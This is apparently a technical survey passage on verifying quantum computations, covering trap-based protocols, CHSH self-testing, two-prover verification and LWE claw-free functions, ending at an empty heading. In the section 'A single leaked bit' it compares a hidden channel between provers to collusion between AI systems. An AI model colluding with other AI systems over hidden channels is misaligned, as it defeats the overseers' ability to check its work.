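In Fitzsimons and Kashefi's protocol, the verifier accepts only if every trap is correct, which is too strict for real hardware. An honest device that gets 1% of its traps wrong would have about a 0.004% chance of passing a thousand of them.

Drmota and colleagues use a protocol that allows some test rounds to fail. The verifier sets the limit somewhat above the failure rate it expects from an honest device. For a yes/no problem, it can take the majority answer from the computation rounds, so a few errors there don't change the result. To change it, a dishonest prover has to corrupt a large share of those rounds, and because it cannot recognise the tests, it corrupts many of them too. The verifier doesn't need to know whether noise or a dishonest prover caused a given failure.

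For a computation on n qubits, the highest safe limit is about 1 − (3/4)^(2/n). That is 25% for two qubits, 5.6% for ten and 0.6% for a hundred, so larger computations need better hardware or error correction. Broadbent and colleagues had already proposed combining traps with error correction. In their scheme, the verifier uses the traps to estimate the error rate and accepts if the code can correct errors at that rate. A dishonest prover can then set off a few traps without being rejected, and the verifier compensates by using a stronger code.

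The bounds above no longer apply if the verifier's source leaks secret information about where the traps are, because the prover can then answer the traps correctly and lie everywhere else. For example, if the source sometimes emits two photons in the same state instead of one, the prover can measure the spare photon to learn about θ and use the other to continue the protocol. Small leaks can also add up. At 0.031 bits per step, a computation of 1,000 steps could reveal up to 31 bits.

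Accidental imperfections in the source are less of a problem. According to the review *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution* (2024), Gheorghiu and colleagues proved in 2015 that the protocol of Fitzsimons and Kashefi tolerates imperfectly prepared qubits. This helps little if the verifier bought the source from the prover, who may have tampered with it. Broadbent and colleagues proposed replacing the source with a second prover that prepares the qubits and is entangled with the first prover but unable to communicate with it.

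## The CHSH game and what a near-perfect score proves

If a second prover replaces the verifier's source, the verifier has no quantum equipment left and receives only classical answers. It needs other evidence that the provers hold entangled qubits and measure them as instructed. The CHSH game, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, can provide that evidence. Two players can score close to the quantum maximum only by sharing a Bell pair and making particular measurements on it, so the verifier can infer from the score what happens inside devices it cannot inspect.

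### The game

The verifier sends a random bit x to one player, Alice, and an independent random bit y to the other, Bob. Alice answers with a bit a and Bob with a bit b. They win if a XOR b equals x AND y, which means they must give different answers when both questions are 1 and the same answer otherwise. They can agree on any plan beforehand, but they can't communicate once the questions arrive, so neither knows what the other was asked.

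Suppose first that each player's answer depends only on the question. Alice answers a₀ or a₁, and Bob answers b₀ or b₁. To win every time, they would need

a₀ ⊕ b₀ = 0, a₀ ⊕ b₁ = 0, a₁ ⊕ b₀ = 0, a₁ ⊕ b₁ = 1,

where ⊕ stands for XOR. Each of the four bits appears twice on the left, so the left sides XOR to 0, but the right sides XOR to 1. At least one equation must fail, and the players win at most 3/4 of the time. They reach 3/4 by always answering 0. Shared coin tosses don't help, because a randomised plan is an average over fixed ones.

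The players can do better with a shared Bell pair. *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* (Cleve, Høyer and colleagues, 2010) describes the best strategy. Each player measures at an angle θ that depends on the question, answering 0 for the outcome cos θ|0⟩ + sin θ|1⟩ and 1 for the outcome −sin θ|0⟩ + cos θ|1⟩. (These angles differ from the ones in blind computation, which changed the phase of |1⟩.) An angle of 0° is a Z measurement and 45° is an X measurement. If Alice measures at α and Bob at β, their answers agree with probability cos²(α − β).

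| x, y | Alice's angle | Bob's angle | Difference | Answers must | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0° | 22.5° | 22.5° | agree | cos²(22.5°) |
| 0, 1 | 0° | −22.5° | 22.5° | agree | cos²(22.5°) |
| 1, 0 | 45° | 22.5° | 22.5° | agree | cos²(22.5°) |
| 1, 1 | 45° | −22.5° | 67.5° | differ | sin²(67.5°) |

All four probabilities are equal to cos²(π/8), or about 0.854.

### Why nobody can do better, or do as well differently

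For the proof, it helps to count answers as +1 (for 0) and −1 (for 1). Let A₀ and A₁ be the operators for Alice's two measurements, and B₀ and B₁ the operators for Bob's. The CHSH expression is

C = A₀B₀ + A₀B₁ + A₁B₀ − A₁B₁,

and its average S is the players' score. They win with probability (4 + S)/8, so the classical limit of 3/4 corresponds to S = 2, and cos²(π/8) corresponds to S = 2√2, or about 2.828.

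Each operator squares to 1, because its only values are +1 and −1. (More general measurements fit this description too, if the device includes some extra qubits.) Alice's operators also commute with Bob's, because they act on separate devices. The review *Self-testing of quantum systems* (2019) uses these two facts to derive the identity

2√2 − C = (1/√2) · [((A₀ + A₁)/√2 − B₀)² + ((A₀ − A₁)/√2 − B₁)²].

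Expanding the squares confirms it. The terms in A₀A₁ + A₁A₀ cancel and the squares of single operators add up to 4, leaving 4 − √2·C. Multiplying by the factor in front gives 2√2 − C.

The average of a square is never negative, so S is at most 2√2 for any state and measurements, and for devices of any size. This is Tsirelson's bound, and the strategy in the table reaches it.

The same identity shows what a perfect score requires. If S = 2√2, both squares have an average of zero. For a state |ψ⟩ and an operator P of this kind, the average of P² is the squared length of the vector P|ψ⟩, so both vectors must vanish:

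B₀|ψ⟩ = (A₀ + A₁)/√2 |ψ⟩ and B₁|ψ⟩ = (A₀ − A₁)/√2 |ψ⟩.

Applying the first relation twice gives B₀²|ψ⟩ = ((A₀ + A₁)/√2)²|ψ⟩. Since B₀² = 1, the left side is |ψ⟩. The right side expands to |ψ⟩ + ½(A₀A₁ + A₁A₀)|ψ⟩, so (A₀A₁ + A₁A₀)|ψ⟩ = 0. This means that Alice's measurements anticommute on the state, as Z and X do. A similar substitution shows that Bob's do too.

In the right coordinates, two anticommuting operators that square to 1 behave exactly like Z and X on a single qubit. So Alice's device contains a qubit, and her two questions make it measure that qubit in Z and X. Adding and subtracting the relations above gives A₀|ψ⟩ = (B₀ + B₁)/√2 |ψ⟩ and A₁|ψ⟩ = (B₀ − B₁)/√2 |ψ⟩, where the operators on the right are Bob's Z and X. The two qubits would therefore always agree if both players measured Z, and also if both measured X, which is true only of the Bell pair.

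The conclusion holds "up to a local change of coordinates" because nobody can tell from the answers how a device stores its qubit, and because a device may hold any amount of other matter that the measurements don't act on. The formal proof gives each player a fresh qubit in the state |0⟩ and builds a circuit from that player's measurement operators. Each player's circuit moves the hidden qubit into the fresh one, leaving the two fresh qubits in a Bell pair, together with an unrelated leftover state. The proof requires only that these circuits exist, so nobody has to run them.

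This property is called rigidity, and using it to certify a device is called self-testing. The proof of rigidity assumes quantum mechanics, since it describes the devices with quantum states and operators. The classical limit of 3/4 does not require that assumption.

### A score slightly below the maximum

The lecture notes *The device-independent outlook on quantum physics* (2013) point out that no real experiment reaches 2√2 exactly, so the argument has to hold when there are small errors. If S = 2√2 − ε, then by the identity, the squared lengths of the two vectors add up to √2·ε instead of zero.

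Take ε = 0.001. The squared lengths add up to 0.00141, so the shorter vector has a length of at most 0.027. Suppose it is the first one, and write E for (A₀ + A₁)/√2. Because E commutes with B₀,

(A₀A₁ + A₁A₀)/2 = E² − B₀² = (E + B₀)(E − B₀).

The factor E + B₀ can stretch a vector by at most 1 + √2, so (A₀A₁ + A₁A₀)|ψ⟩ has length at most 2 × 2.414 × 0.027, or about 0.13. If the second vector is shorter, the same steps give the same bound. The length would be 0 for measurements that anticommute exactly and 2 for measurements that commute. In general, the bound is about 4√ε, so halving the bound requires a score four times closer to the maximum.

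Getting a good bound on the state took more work. *Robust self-testing of the singlet* (McKague, Yang and Scarani, 2012) gave an explicit bound that grows as the fourth root of ε. For ε = 0.001 it is about 2.05, which rules nothing out, because two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart. *Classical command of quantum systems via rigidity of CHSH games* (Reichardt, Unger and Vazirani, 2012) showed that the state and the measurements are both within a distance of order √ε of the ideal.

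The best bound now in use is stated as a fidelity, which is the probability that the extracted pair would pass a perfect test for being a Bell pair. Storz, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Complete Self-Testing of a System of Remote Superconducting Qubits*, give it as

fidelity ≥ 1/2 + (1/2)(S − 2.106)/(2.828 − 2.106).

For ε = 0.001, the fidelity bound is 99.93%. Two unentangled qubits can have a fidelity of 1/2 with a Bell pair, so the bound is informative only for scores above 2.106. Theorists have shown that no bound of this kind can work below about 2.05. A score of 2.03 would therefore rule out a classical explanation without certifying a Bell pair.

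The verifier sees only wins and losses, not S. A shortfall of ε = 0.001 in S lowers the winning probability by 0.000125, from 0.853553 to 0.853428. If the verifier sets its pass mark halfway between these probabilities, then by Hoeffding's inequality about 590 million rounds are enough for perfect players to pass, and for players below the lower figure to fail, each with 99% probability. The number of rounds grows as 1/ε². Since the error in the measurements shrinks only as √ε, halving that error takes sixteen times as many rounds.

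The players may remember earlier rounds and change their strategy as they go. A version of Hoeffding's inequality covers this case with the same number of rounds, but the verifier then learns only their average winning probability over the whole run.

Some other games need far fewer rounds because quantum players can win them every time. In the magic square game, Alice fills in a row or column of a 3 × 3 grid with bits, and Bob fills in one cell of that row or column. Rows must have an even sum, columns must have an odd sum, and the players must agree on the shared cell. No grid satisfies all six conditions, so classical players win at most 17/18 of the time, but players with two Bell pairs can always win. The verifier can therefore reject at the first loss, and about 4,600 rounds give it a 99% chance of catching players who lose one round in a thousand. In the CHSH game, as in post hoc verification,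 detecting a difference of 0.001 takes about 9.2 million rounds.

### From one pair to many

A useful computation needs many Bell pairs, and a good score in a single game certifies only one. One way to certify more is to play n games one after another. If the players do well in nearly all of them, each game certifies a pair of qubits, but these might not be n different pairs. The qubits used in different games could overlap, or their location could depend on earlier answers. For example, Alice and Bob could keep two Bell pairs for the last game and let their earlier answers determine which one to use.

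Reichardt and colleagues proved that such strategies cannot differ much from the honest one. If the players win close to the optimal share of a long sequence of games, then at the start of most blocks of consecutive games they share nearly independent Bell pairs, one per game, and measure them in turn. Block length grows as a small power of the total number of games.

The proof relies on the fact that any operation on one half of a Bell pair has the same effect as a matching operation on the other half. We can therefore imagine Bob carrying out Alice's later measurements on his own side, where they can't disturb the qubit she has already measured. Her real measurements have nearly the same effect, so they must leave that qubit almost undisturbed, and she must be using a separate qubit each time. The paper calls the resulting scheme for controlling quantum devices impractical, although its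 overhead is polynomial.

The verifier can also send the questions for all n games at once. *Parallel self-testing of (tilted) EPR pairs via copies of (tilted) CHSH* (2016) shows that if the players' answers come within ε of the optimal score in every game, their state is close to n Bell pairs (EPR pairs). But in the tests of this period, the permitted ε shrank as n grew. For a related test, 2-out-of-n CHSH, *Quantum delegation with an off-the-shelf device* (2023) gives an error in the state of about n√ε. Ignoring constant factors, an error of 0.1 for 1,000 pairs then requires ε = 10⁻⁸, and establishing such a score takes on the order of 10¹⁶ rounds. At 50,000 rounds per second, that would take more than 6,000 years. If the error were √ε for any number of pairs, 10,000 rounds would be enough.

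Natarajan and Vidick (2016), in *Robust self-testing of many-qubit states*, found the first test whose error does not depend on n. In their Pauli braiding test, the verifier doesn't ask about one qubit at a time. It sends a string s of n bits and asks for the product of the X outcomes on all the qubits where s has a 1, or the product of the Z outcomes on those qubits. Call these measurements X(s) and Z(s). The test has two main ingredients:

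- The linearity test checks that the answers multiply correctly. For random strings s and t, the answers for X(s) and X(t) must multiply to the answer for X(s ⊕ t), and similarly for Z.
- The anticommutation game picks strings s and t that are both 1 in an odd number of places, so that X(s) and Z(t) should anticommute, and uses a CHSH or magic square game to check that they do.

Neither test is enough on its own. Classical players can pass the linearity test by agreeing on a fixed bit for each position and multiplying those bits as asked, and players with a single Bell pair can pass the anticommutation game. Players who come within ε of the optimum in the combined test must hold n Bell pairs and measure them as asked, up to an error that is a fixed power of ε.

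The linearity test keeps the error from growing with n. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld showed that if a function on n-bit strings passes the test at random points with probability 1 − ε, it agrees with an exactly linear function on all but a fraction of order ε of its inputs, however large n is. Holler and Natarajan (2026), in *Classical Verification of Quantum Computation with Quasilinear Resources, from Compiled Nonlocal Games*, explain the quantum version using groups. The test establishes that the players' measurements approximately obey the multiplication rules for X and Z on n qubits. Gowers and Hatami proved that any operators that approximately obey the rules of a group are close to operators that obey them exactly, with an error that also does not grow with n. The guarantee holds on average over random questions, so a player may still behave badly on a few of them.

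Replacing every complex number in the players' strategy with its conjugate doesn't change the probabilities of their answers, so no test based on the answers can distinguish the two versions. The change doesn't affect X and Z, whose matrices contain only real numbers, but it does affect the 45° phase rotations that Broadbent's verifier uses. Protocols that need more than X and Z therefore have to work under either version.

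### Keeping the players apart

This assumes that the players cannot communicate during a round or predict each other's questions. If Alice could send x to Bob, she could always answer 0 and he could answer x AND y, and they would win every round without entanglement. A winning rate above 85.4% would expose the cheating, but they could lose some rounds on purpose to imitate a Bell pair.

Players can also cheat by not answering. Suppose they agree on a random guess for x before each round, and Alice claims that her detector failed whenever the guess is wrong. Bob then knows x in every round that counts, so they win all of them. Half the rounds are missing, but an experimenter who is used to losing photons might not find this suspicious. The first self-tests with photons, from 2018 onwards, left this detection loophole open by assuming that the detected photons were a fair sample. The verifier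 must count every round to close it.

Distance can rule out communication, because no signal travels faster than light. In the experiment by Storz and colleagues, the players are two superconducting qubits 30 metres apart, a distance that light takes about 100 nanoseconds to cross. In each round, the qubits first become entangled by exchanging a microwave photon. Random number generators at each end then choose the questions, and both measurements finish before light could carry either question to the other side. The team has to trust the generators, since distance alone does not make the questions unpredictable.

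The team ran 16.8 million rounds in about 40 minutes, counted all of them, and did not assume that they were independent. The average score was 2.236, a winning rate of 78%. With 99% confidence, this certifies a Bell pair with a fidelity of at least 58.9%, compared with the 50% that unentangled qubits could reach. It also certifies a measurement fidelity of at least 89.5%, compared with the 85.4% possible without any quantum advantage. A conventional analysis, which depends on trusting the measuring equipment, gives a state fidelity of 83.9%.

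The only earlier self-test to close both loopholes used neutral atoms and took several months to collect its data, because it completed only about one round every 30 seconds. The superconducting system is fast enough, but its score is far below 2.828, mainly because photons get lost between the two qubits. Storz and colleagues expect a score above 2.3 if they allow more time for the measurements, but a signal could then travel between the qubits before the round ends.

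In a single-pair test, the devices may communicate between rounds, and in this experiment they have to do so to create a new Bell pair. In the stricter sequential test of Reichardt and colleagues, the players share all their entanglement at the start and must stay isolated until the last game, because otherwise they could agree between games on which qubits to use. Keeping them isolated by distance is impractical for that long, since a one-second run would require them to be 300,000 kilometres apart. The verifier would have to rely on shielding instead, as experiments with two ions in the same trap have done.

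## Verifying a whole computation with two entangled provers

The CHSH game can show that two provers share Bell pairs and measure them in Z and X. A quantum computation also needs gates, and the verifier has to know that the provers apply the right ones. *A classical leash for a quantum system* (Reichardt, Unger and Vazirani, 2012) gave the first protocol that lets a classical verifier check this. The protocol reduces the computation to two tasks, preparing small states and comparing pairs of qubits, and gives each task to a different prover. The verifier can then use each prover to check the other.

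### Gates by teleportation

The protocol relies on teleportation, which moves a qubit's state without moving the qubit. Suppose Alice holds a qubit in the state |ψ⟩ and one half of a Bell pair. She makes a Bell measurement on the two, which returns one bit for whether the qubits agree in Z and another for whether they agree in X. This leaves the other half of the pair in the state |ψ⟩, except for a possible bit flip, sign flip or both, which the two bits identify.

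If someone applied a gate to the other half beforehand, the state comes out with that gate applied. For example, a Bell pair with a Hadamard gate on one half (which swaps |0⟩ with |+⟩ and |1⟩ with |−⟩) works as a ready-made Hadamard gate. Any flip now happens before the gate, but a bit flip before a Hadamard has the same effect as a sign flip after it, so the verifier only needs to record the flips and reinterpret later results. The same method works for the CNOT gate.

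Those two gates are not enough for every quantum computation, so the protocol adds a gate G, which rotates |0⟩ to cos(22.5°)|0⟩ + sin(22.5°)|1⟩. Half the time, the flips before G leave an error that only another Hadamard can remove, so the verifier next sends the state through a Hadamard pair. Otherwise, it sends the state through a plain Bell pair, which changes nothing.

Bob prepares these resources in blocks by measuring his halves of eleven Bell pairs. His measurements turn Alice's halves into a |0⟩, a plain Bell pair, a Hadamard pair, a G pair and a four-qubit CNOT state, up to flips that depend on his results. Alice then connects the resources into a circuit by making Bell measurements on the qubits that the verifier names.

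### Four parts that look like two

The verifier secretly chooses one of four parts. Each starts with CHSH games, and in three of them the verifier switches at least one prover to a new task at a random point.

| Part | Bob's task after the switch | Alice's task after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| CHSH games | Play CHSH | Play CHSH |
| State check | Prepare resources | Play CHSH |
| Operation check | Play CHSH | Make Bell measurements |
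| Computation | Prepare resources | Make Bell measurements |

In the state check, Alice applies her CHSH measurements to the states that Bob has prepared, and the verifier compares her results with the expected statistics. The CHSH game certifies measurements in the X and Z bases but not in the Y basis, which would also be needed to identify an arbitrary state. Reichardt and colleagues prove that X and Z are enough for the states used here.

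In the operation check, Alice makes Bell measurements on random pairs of her qubits while Bob measures their partners. For example, if Bob measures both partners in Z and gets 0 for each, Alice must report that her two qubits agree in Z. An honest Alice always reports this correctly, so the verifier can reject after one wrong answer.

The verifier cannot check Bob's operations the way it checks the states on Alice's side. Bob could cheat once by shifting all his qubits by one place, and a statistical test would probably miss it. If he then used the shifted positions consistently, he would apply every operation to the wrong qubit but still produce the right states on Alice's side. This doesn't matter for the computation, because it needs only the right states from Bob and the right operations from Alice.

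Bob cannot tell whether he is preparing resources for the state check or the computation, and Alice cannot tell whether her Bell measurements are for the operation check or the computation. The verifier also sends dummy messages so that neither prover can work this out from the timing.

Soundness follows in three steps. If the provers do well enough at CHSH, rigidity implies that they share Bell pairs and measure them correctly. Alice's CHSH results are then reliable evidence about Bob's states, and Bob's about Alice's operations. Finally, both provers must behave in the computation as they do in the checks, so the computation must be nearly correct.

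This argument needs near-perfect scores on the tests, so the verifier can run the computation only rarely. Suppose it does so one time in 1,000 and otherwise picks one of the three tests at random. If honest provers pass the computation with probability 2/3, the verifier accepts them about 99.967% of the time. Dishonest provers accepted more than 99.95% of the time would have to pass each test at least 99.85% of the time. If that is enough to force nearly honest behaviour, they can pass the computation only about 1/3 of the time, so the verifier would accept them at most about 99.93% of the time, which contradicts the assumed 99.95%. The verifier then has to repeat the protocol many times to distinguish 99.967% from 99.95%. For larger circuits, it must run the computation even more rarely.

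### Questions that depend on earlier answers

This argument has a gap, because the verifier chooses its questions in advance in the checks, but in the computation some of its questions to Alice depend on earlier answers. Reichardt and colleagues give an example of how provers could exploit such a difference. Suppose Bob measures 20 Bell pairs and reports the 20 bits, and the verifier then sends Alice a 20-bit string that tells her which other qubit to measure. Alice compares the string with her halves of Bob's pairs and cheats only if they match. She passes the test if the string is random, because she then cheats only about once in a million times, but she cheats every time if the verifier uses Bob's answers as the string.

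In the actual protocol, the only choice that depends on earlier answers is whether to use a Hadamard pair or a plain pair after each G gate. The verifier could instead fix its questions to Alice in advance and, when necessary, swap the positions of those two resources in its instructions to Bob. Because it assigns all the positions at random, both methods produce exactly the same distribution of messages, so Alice learns nothing from the adaptive questions. Each prover sees only random positions, so the protocol is also blind, meaning that neither prover learns anything about the circuit except its size.

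### Replacing Broadbent's verifier

By one estimate, the resources this protocol needs grow as the 8192nd power of the number of gates. *Verifier-on-a-Leash* (Coladangelo, Grilo and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of this overhead by starting from Broadbent's protocol. In the version used in her proof, the verifier and the prover share Bell pairs, and the verifier measures its own halves. *Verifier-on-a-Leash* gives those measurements to a second prover, which doesn't need a general-purpose quantum computer. The first prover runs the circuit as before.

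The classical verifier needs to constrain only the measuring prover. If that prover measures correctly, it and the classical verifier together behave like Broadbent's verifier, and her proof already covers anything the computing prover might do. The classical verifier sometimes runs the computation and sometimes a rigidity test. In both cases, it can send the measuring prover a list that assigns one of five measurements to each qubit, drawn from the same distribution, so that prover cannot tell the computation from the test.

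The five measurements are X, Y, Z and two diagonal combinations of X and Y. The Pauli braiding test certifies only X and Z, so Coladangelo and colleagues extended it to check how the measurements transform one another. For example, applying X before and after (X + Y)/√2 must give (X − Y)/√2. As in the original test, the error does not grow with the number of qubits.

For a circuit of g gates, the total resources needed grow only as g log g. The number of rounds grows with the circuit's depth, because some measurements depend on earlier results. The paper's Dog-Walker variant uses a constant number of rounds but reveals the input to the measuring prover. In both protocols, the verifier has to hear from one prover before it finishes questioning the other. A signal could travel between them in that time, so distance cannot guarantee that the provers don't communicate, and the verifier has to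 assume they don't.

### One round with a history state

*Relativistic verifiable delegation of quantum computation* (Grilo, 2017) solved this problem by adapting post hoc verification into a protocol where the verifier asks both provers one question each, at the same time. One prover, the sender, holds the history state and teleports it to the other, the measurer, which makes the measurements the verifier would otherwise make. An earlier game by Natarajan and Vidick split an encoded version of the state among seven provers.

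The verifier sends the measurer a random list that assigns X, Z or no measurement to its half of each Bell pair. The verifier also picks a check at random, chooses pairs whose assigned measurements match it, and tells the sender only which pairs to use for teleportation.

In the earlier example of a single NOT gate, the history state is a Bell pair, and one check requires its two qubits to give the same result when measured in Z. Suppose the provers share eight further Bell pairs, and the measurer's list is X, none, Z, X, none, Z, none, X. For the Z check, the verifier tells the sender to use pairs 3 and 6, the two marked Z. The sender teleports the history state through them and reports a bit flip on the first qubit only. If the measurer reports 1 for pair 3 and 0 for pair 6, the verifier corrects the 1 to a 0. The two results now agree, so the state passes the check.

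In other rounds, the verifier runs the Pauli braiding test. The measurer receives the same kind of list in both types of round, so it has to measure honestly. The sender can tell the rounds apart, but this does not help it, because it cannot learn from the pair numbers which check the verifier has chosen. The soundness argument for post hoc verification therefore still applies.

Grilo's protocol also avoids the shrinking gap of post hoc verification. It replaces the Hamiltonian with a larger one that combines many copies, which keeps the difference in acceptance probability between true and false claims above a constant for circuits of any size. This requires more entanglement. A circuit with n qubits and g gates needs about n × g² Bell pairs, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with about n + g for the leash protocol. For 100 qubits and 1,000 gates, that is roughly 100 million pairs instead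 of 1,100.

Because there is only one round, the verifier can use the speed of light to stop the provers from communicating. It places a trusted agent beside each prover to deliver the question and collect the answer, which stops the provers from moving closer to get their questions early. The verifier rejects any answer that arrives late enough for a signal to have travelled between the provers. If the measurements take a microsecond, the provers must be more than 300 metres apart. Because the sender knows the circuit, it can prepare the history state in advance, but the protocol is not blind.

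### What the separation buys

Separating the provers gives the verifier a proof rather than an argument, with no cryptographic assumption. *A Relativizing MIP for BQP* (Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) notes that honest provers in these protocols need only polynomial-time quantum circuits and polynomially many Bell pairs. Gottesman asked whether a single prover limited to polynomial-time quantum computation could also give the verifier a proof. That question is still open, as is whether several such provers could do so without entanglement.

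If honest provers can have unlimited power too, classical verifiers can check far more than BQP. Researchers at first expected entanglement to weaken such verifiers by helping provers coordinate their lies, as Vidick recalls in Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Expand the Frontier of Verifiable Knowledge*. *MIP* = RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) showed that entanglement instead makes these verifiers much more powerful, by proving that the classes MIP* and RE are equal. MIP* is the class of problems that a classical polynomial-time verifier can check with several all-powerful, entangled provers. RE is the class of problems for which some program halts and accepts exactly when the answer is yes, but may otherwise run forever. It includes the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops, and which no algorithm can solve. The proof gives an efficient way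 to turn any program into a one-round game for two players. If the program halts, entangled players can win with certainty, and if it runs forever, they win with probability at most 1/2. The verifier can therefore confirm that a program halts, however long it takes, but cannot confirm that one runs forever. The honest provers are not realistic machines, though. The proof repeatedly compresses games, and a single compression can require a number of qubits exponential in n, the size parameter of the game. No computable function can limit the entanglement needed across all programs, because an algorithm could then search every strategy within the limit and solve the halting problem. The theorem shows what polynomial-time verifiers could check in principle, but gives no efficient way to check a quantum computer.

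### A single leaked bit

A hidden channel between the provers, the counterpart of collusion between AI systems, removes the guarantee. In the protocol of Reichardt and colleagues, it is enough for Bob to secretly tell Alice, in one bit, whether he is preparing resources. If he is, and the verifier has asked her for Bell measurements, she knows this is the computation. She can then behave honestly in every test and flip the last result she reports in the computation. If the circuit nearly always outputs 0, the verifier will read the output as 1 and accept a false claim. The verifier cannot detect this from the test results, because they are exactly what honest provers would produce.

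Grilo's protocol has the same weakness. If the measurer could tell the sender which measurements to expect, the sender could choose a different state for each check. The speed of light rules this out during the single round, provided the agents are trustworthy and the questions do not leak beforehand.

Keeping the provers apart also makes the task harder for honest provers, who have to share and store large amounts of entanglement over a distance. Storz and colleagues entangled their two qubits afresh for every round, whereas Grilo's provers need all their Bell pairs before the questions arrive. Coladangelo and colleagues describe a small demonstration of a two-prover protocol based on the one by Reichardt and colleagues. The demonstration used a three-qubit circuit to factor 15 and needed only about 6,000 CHSH tests, but the experimenters had to assume that the devices behaved independently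 and in the same way each time, which a dishonest prover would have no reason to do.

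## A cryptographic secret that constrains a single quantum device

With only one prover, the verifier cannot rely on separating provers, but it can keep a secret from the device. *A Cryptographic Test of Quantumness and Certifiable Randomness* (Brakerski, Christiano and colleagues, 2018) showed how a classical verifier can give a quantum device a function that anyone can compute, while withholding information about the function that the device cannot work out. The device can then answer either of two questions but not both, much as measuring a qubit yields either its Z outcome or its X outcome. The verifier can check whichever answer the device gives. This holds only if the device cannot solve the learning with errors problem.

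### Learning with errors

Oded Regev introduced learning with errors (LWE) in 2005. Its noisy linear equations hide a list of whole numbers, and all arithmetic is modulo a number q, so only the remainder after division by q counts. With q = 23 and two secret numbers, the equations might be

- 4s₁ + 9s₂ ≈ 6
- 13s₁ + 2s₂ ≈ 6
- 8s₁ + 15s₂ ≈ 14
- 20s₁ + 6s₂ ≈ 11

where each right-hand side may be off by 1 in either direction. The secret is s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 7, for which the exact values are 6, 7, 14 and 10. If there were no errors, any two of these equations would be enough to find it. Treating the first two as exact gives s₁ = 16 and s₂ = 14, which is wrong about both numbers and misses each of the other right-hand sides by 2.

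One can solve this example by trying all nine combinations of errors in the first two equations, since only the true secret also fits the other two. With n unknowns, there are 3ⁿ combinations to try. For suitable choices of q and the noise, every known method, classical or quantum, takes time that grows faster than any polynomial in n.

In matrix form, the public information is a random matrix A and the vector As + e, where s is the secret and e is the noise. Cryptographers usually assume that no efficient device can even distinguish As + e from a random vector.

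A trapdoor is extra information that makes the problem easy. In the example, subtracting the third equation from the first and adding the fourth cancels the s₂ terms, because 9 − 15 + 6 = 0, and leaves 16s₁ ≈ 3 with an error of at most 3. Adding the last three equations also cancels the s₂ terms, because 2 + 15 + 6 = 23 counts as 0, and leaves 18s₁ ≈ 8, again with an error of at most 3. Only s₁ = 3 satisfies both, and the original equations then give s₂ = 7.

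The two recipes, (1, 0, −1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 1), are a trapdoor for this matrix. They work because their entries are small. Large entries would multiply the noise until the answer could not be recovered. In Vidick's general description, the recipes are the rows of a secret matrix R, chosen so that noisy equations with the matrix RA are easy to solve. Anyone can find good recipes for four equations by trial and error, but finding them is hard when there are hundreds of unknowns. The verifier avoids this search by generating A and R together, using a method that makes A look uniformly random.

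### A function with two inputs for every output

A trapdoor claw-free function f has these properties:

- Anyone with the public key can compute f efficiently.
- Every output y comes from exactly two inputs, x₀ and x₁, which together form a claw.
- Without the trapdoor, no efficient quantum device can find a claw.
- With the trapdoor, an ordinary computer can work out both inputs from y.

To build a claw-free function f from LWE, the verifier picks a secret vector s whose entries are all 0 or 1, and publishes A and u = As + e. An input to f consists of a bit b and a vector x. The output is Ax + e′ if b = 0 and Ax + u + e′ if b = 1, where e′ is fresh noise. Since u is almost As, the output for b = 1 is almost A(x + s) + e′. The inputs (0, x₀) and (1, x₁) therefore collide when x₁ = x₀ − s. Anyone who found such a pair, or claw, could compute s as x₀ − x₁, which would solve LWE.

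Both kinds of noise are necessary. Without e, anyone could solve for s directly. The noise e′ is needed because the outputs for x₀ and x₁ would otherwise always differ by e and never collide. Making e′ much larger than e hides that difference.

The real construction uses bell-shaped noise, but for a simpler example, suppose every coordinate of e is 1 and every coordinate of e′ is a random whole number from −1,000 to 1,000. In each coordinate, the possible outputs for x₀ run from −1,000 to 1,000 around the corresponding entry of Ax₀, and those for x₁ run from −999 to 1,001 around the same entry. The two ranges share 2,000 of their 2,001 values. But an output must fall in the shared range in every coordinate, so with 1,000 coordinates the overlap is only 61%. Noise of up to a million in either direction would raise it to 99.95%.

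Brakerski and colleagues therefore make the ratio of e′ to e grow faster than any polynomial, which makes the mismatch negligible. The trapdoor still recovers both inputs because q is much larger than e′. The function f now assigns each input a probability distribution instead of a single output, and the two inputs in a claw have almost the same distribution. Mahadev (2018) also uses an approximately two-to-one function in *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations*, and writes that she knew of no way to construct an exact one with all the properties she needed.

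### One state and two measurements

The verifier generates f with its trapdoor and sends the prover only the public key. The prover then does the following.

1. It puts its input register into an equal superposition of all possible inputs.
2. It computes f into a second register.
3. It measures the second register and reports the outcome y to the verifier.

Only two inputs lead to y, so the first register is now in the state (|x₀⟩ + |x₁⟩)/√2, where each string includes the bit b. The prover knows y but neither x₀ nor x₁. The verifier can now make one of two requests.

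If the verifier asks for a preimage, the prover measures every qubit in the Z basis and gets x₀ or x₁ with equal probability. Returning a valid preimage isn't by itself evidence that the prover is quantum, because a classical computer can first pick an input x and then compute y = f(x).

If the verifier asks for an equation, the prover measures every qubit in the X basis, writing 0 for + and 1 for −. The result is a string d for which d·(x₀ ⊕ x₁) = 0, where ⊕ is bitwise XOR and the dot product is mod 2. This means that x₀ and x₁ have the same parity on the positions where d has a 1.

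For example, let x₀ = 010 and x₁ = 111, so that x₀ ⊕ x₁ = 101. The amplitude of each outcome d is ((−1)^(d·x₀) + (−1)^(d·x₁))/4. The two terms reinforce each other if d·x₀ = d·x₁ and cancel otherwise.

| d | d·010 | d·111 | Amplitude | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 25% |
| 001 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | −1/2 | 25% |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
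| 101 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 25% |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | −1/2 | 25% |

The prover gets 000, 010, 101 or 111. The string 000 satisfies the equation for every claw, so a device could send it every time without doing any work. The verifier therefore rejects it.

A prover that has measured a preimage can no longer find an equation from the same state. Its register then holds a single string, such as 010. Measuring that string in the X basis gives all eight values of d with equal probability, so d is valid only half the time. Starting again doesn't help, because the function has so many possible outputs (2⁹⁹⁹ for 1,000-bit inputs) that a new run almost certainly gives a different y.

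### The adaptive hardcore bit

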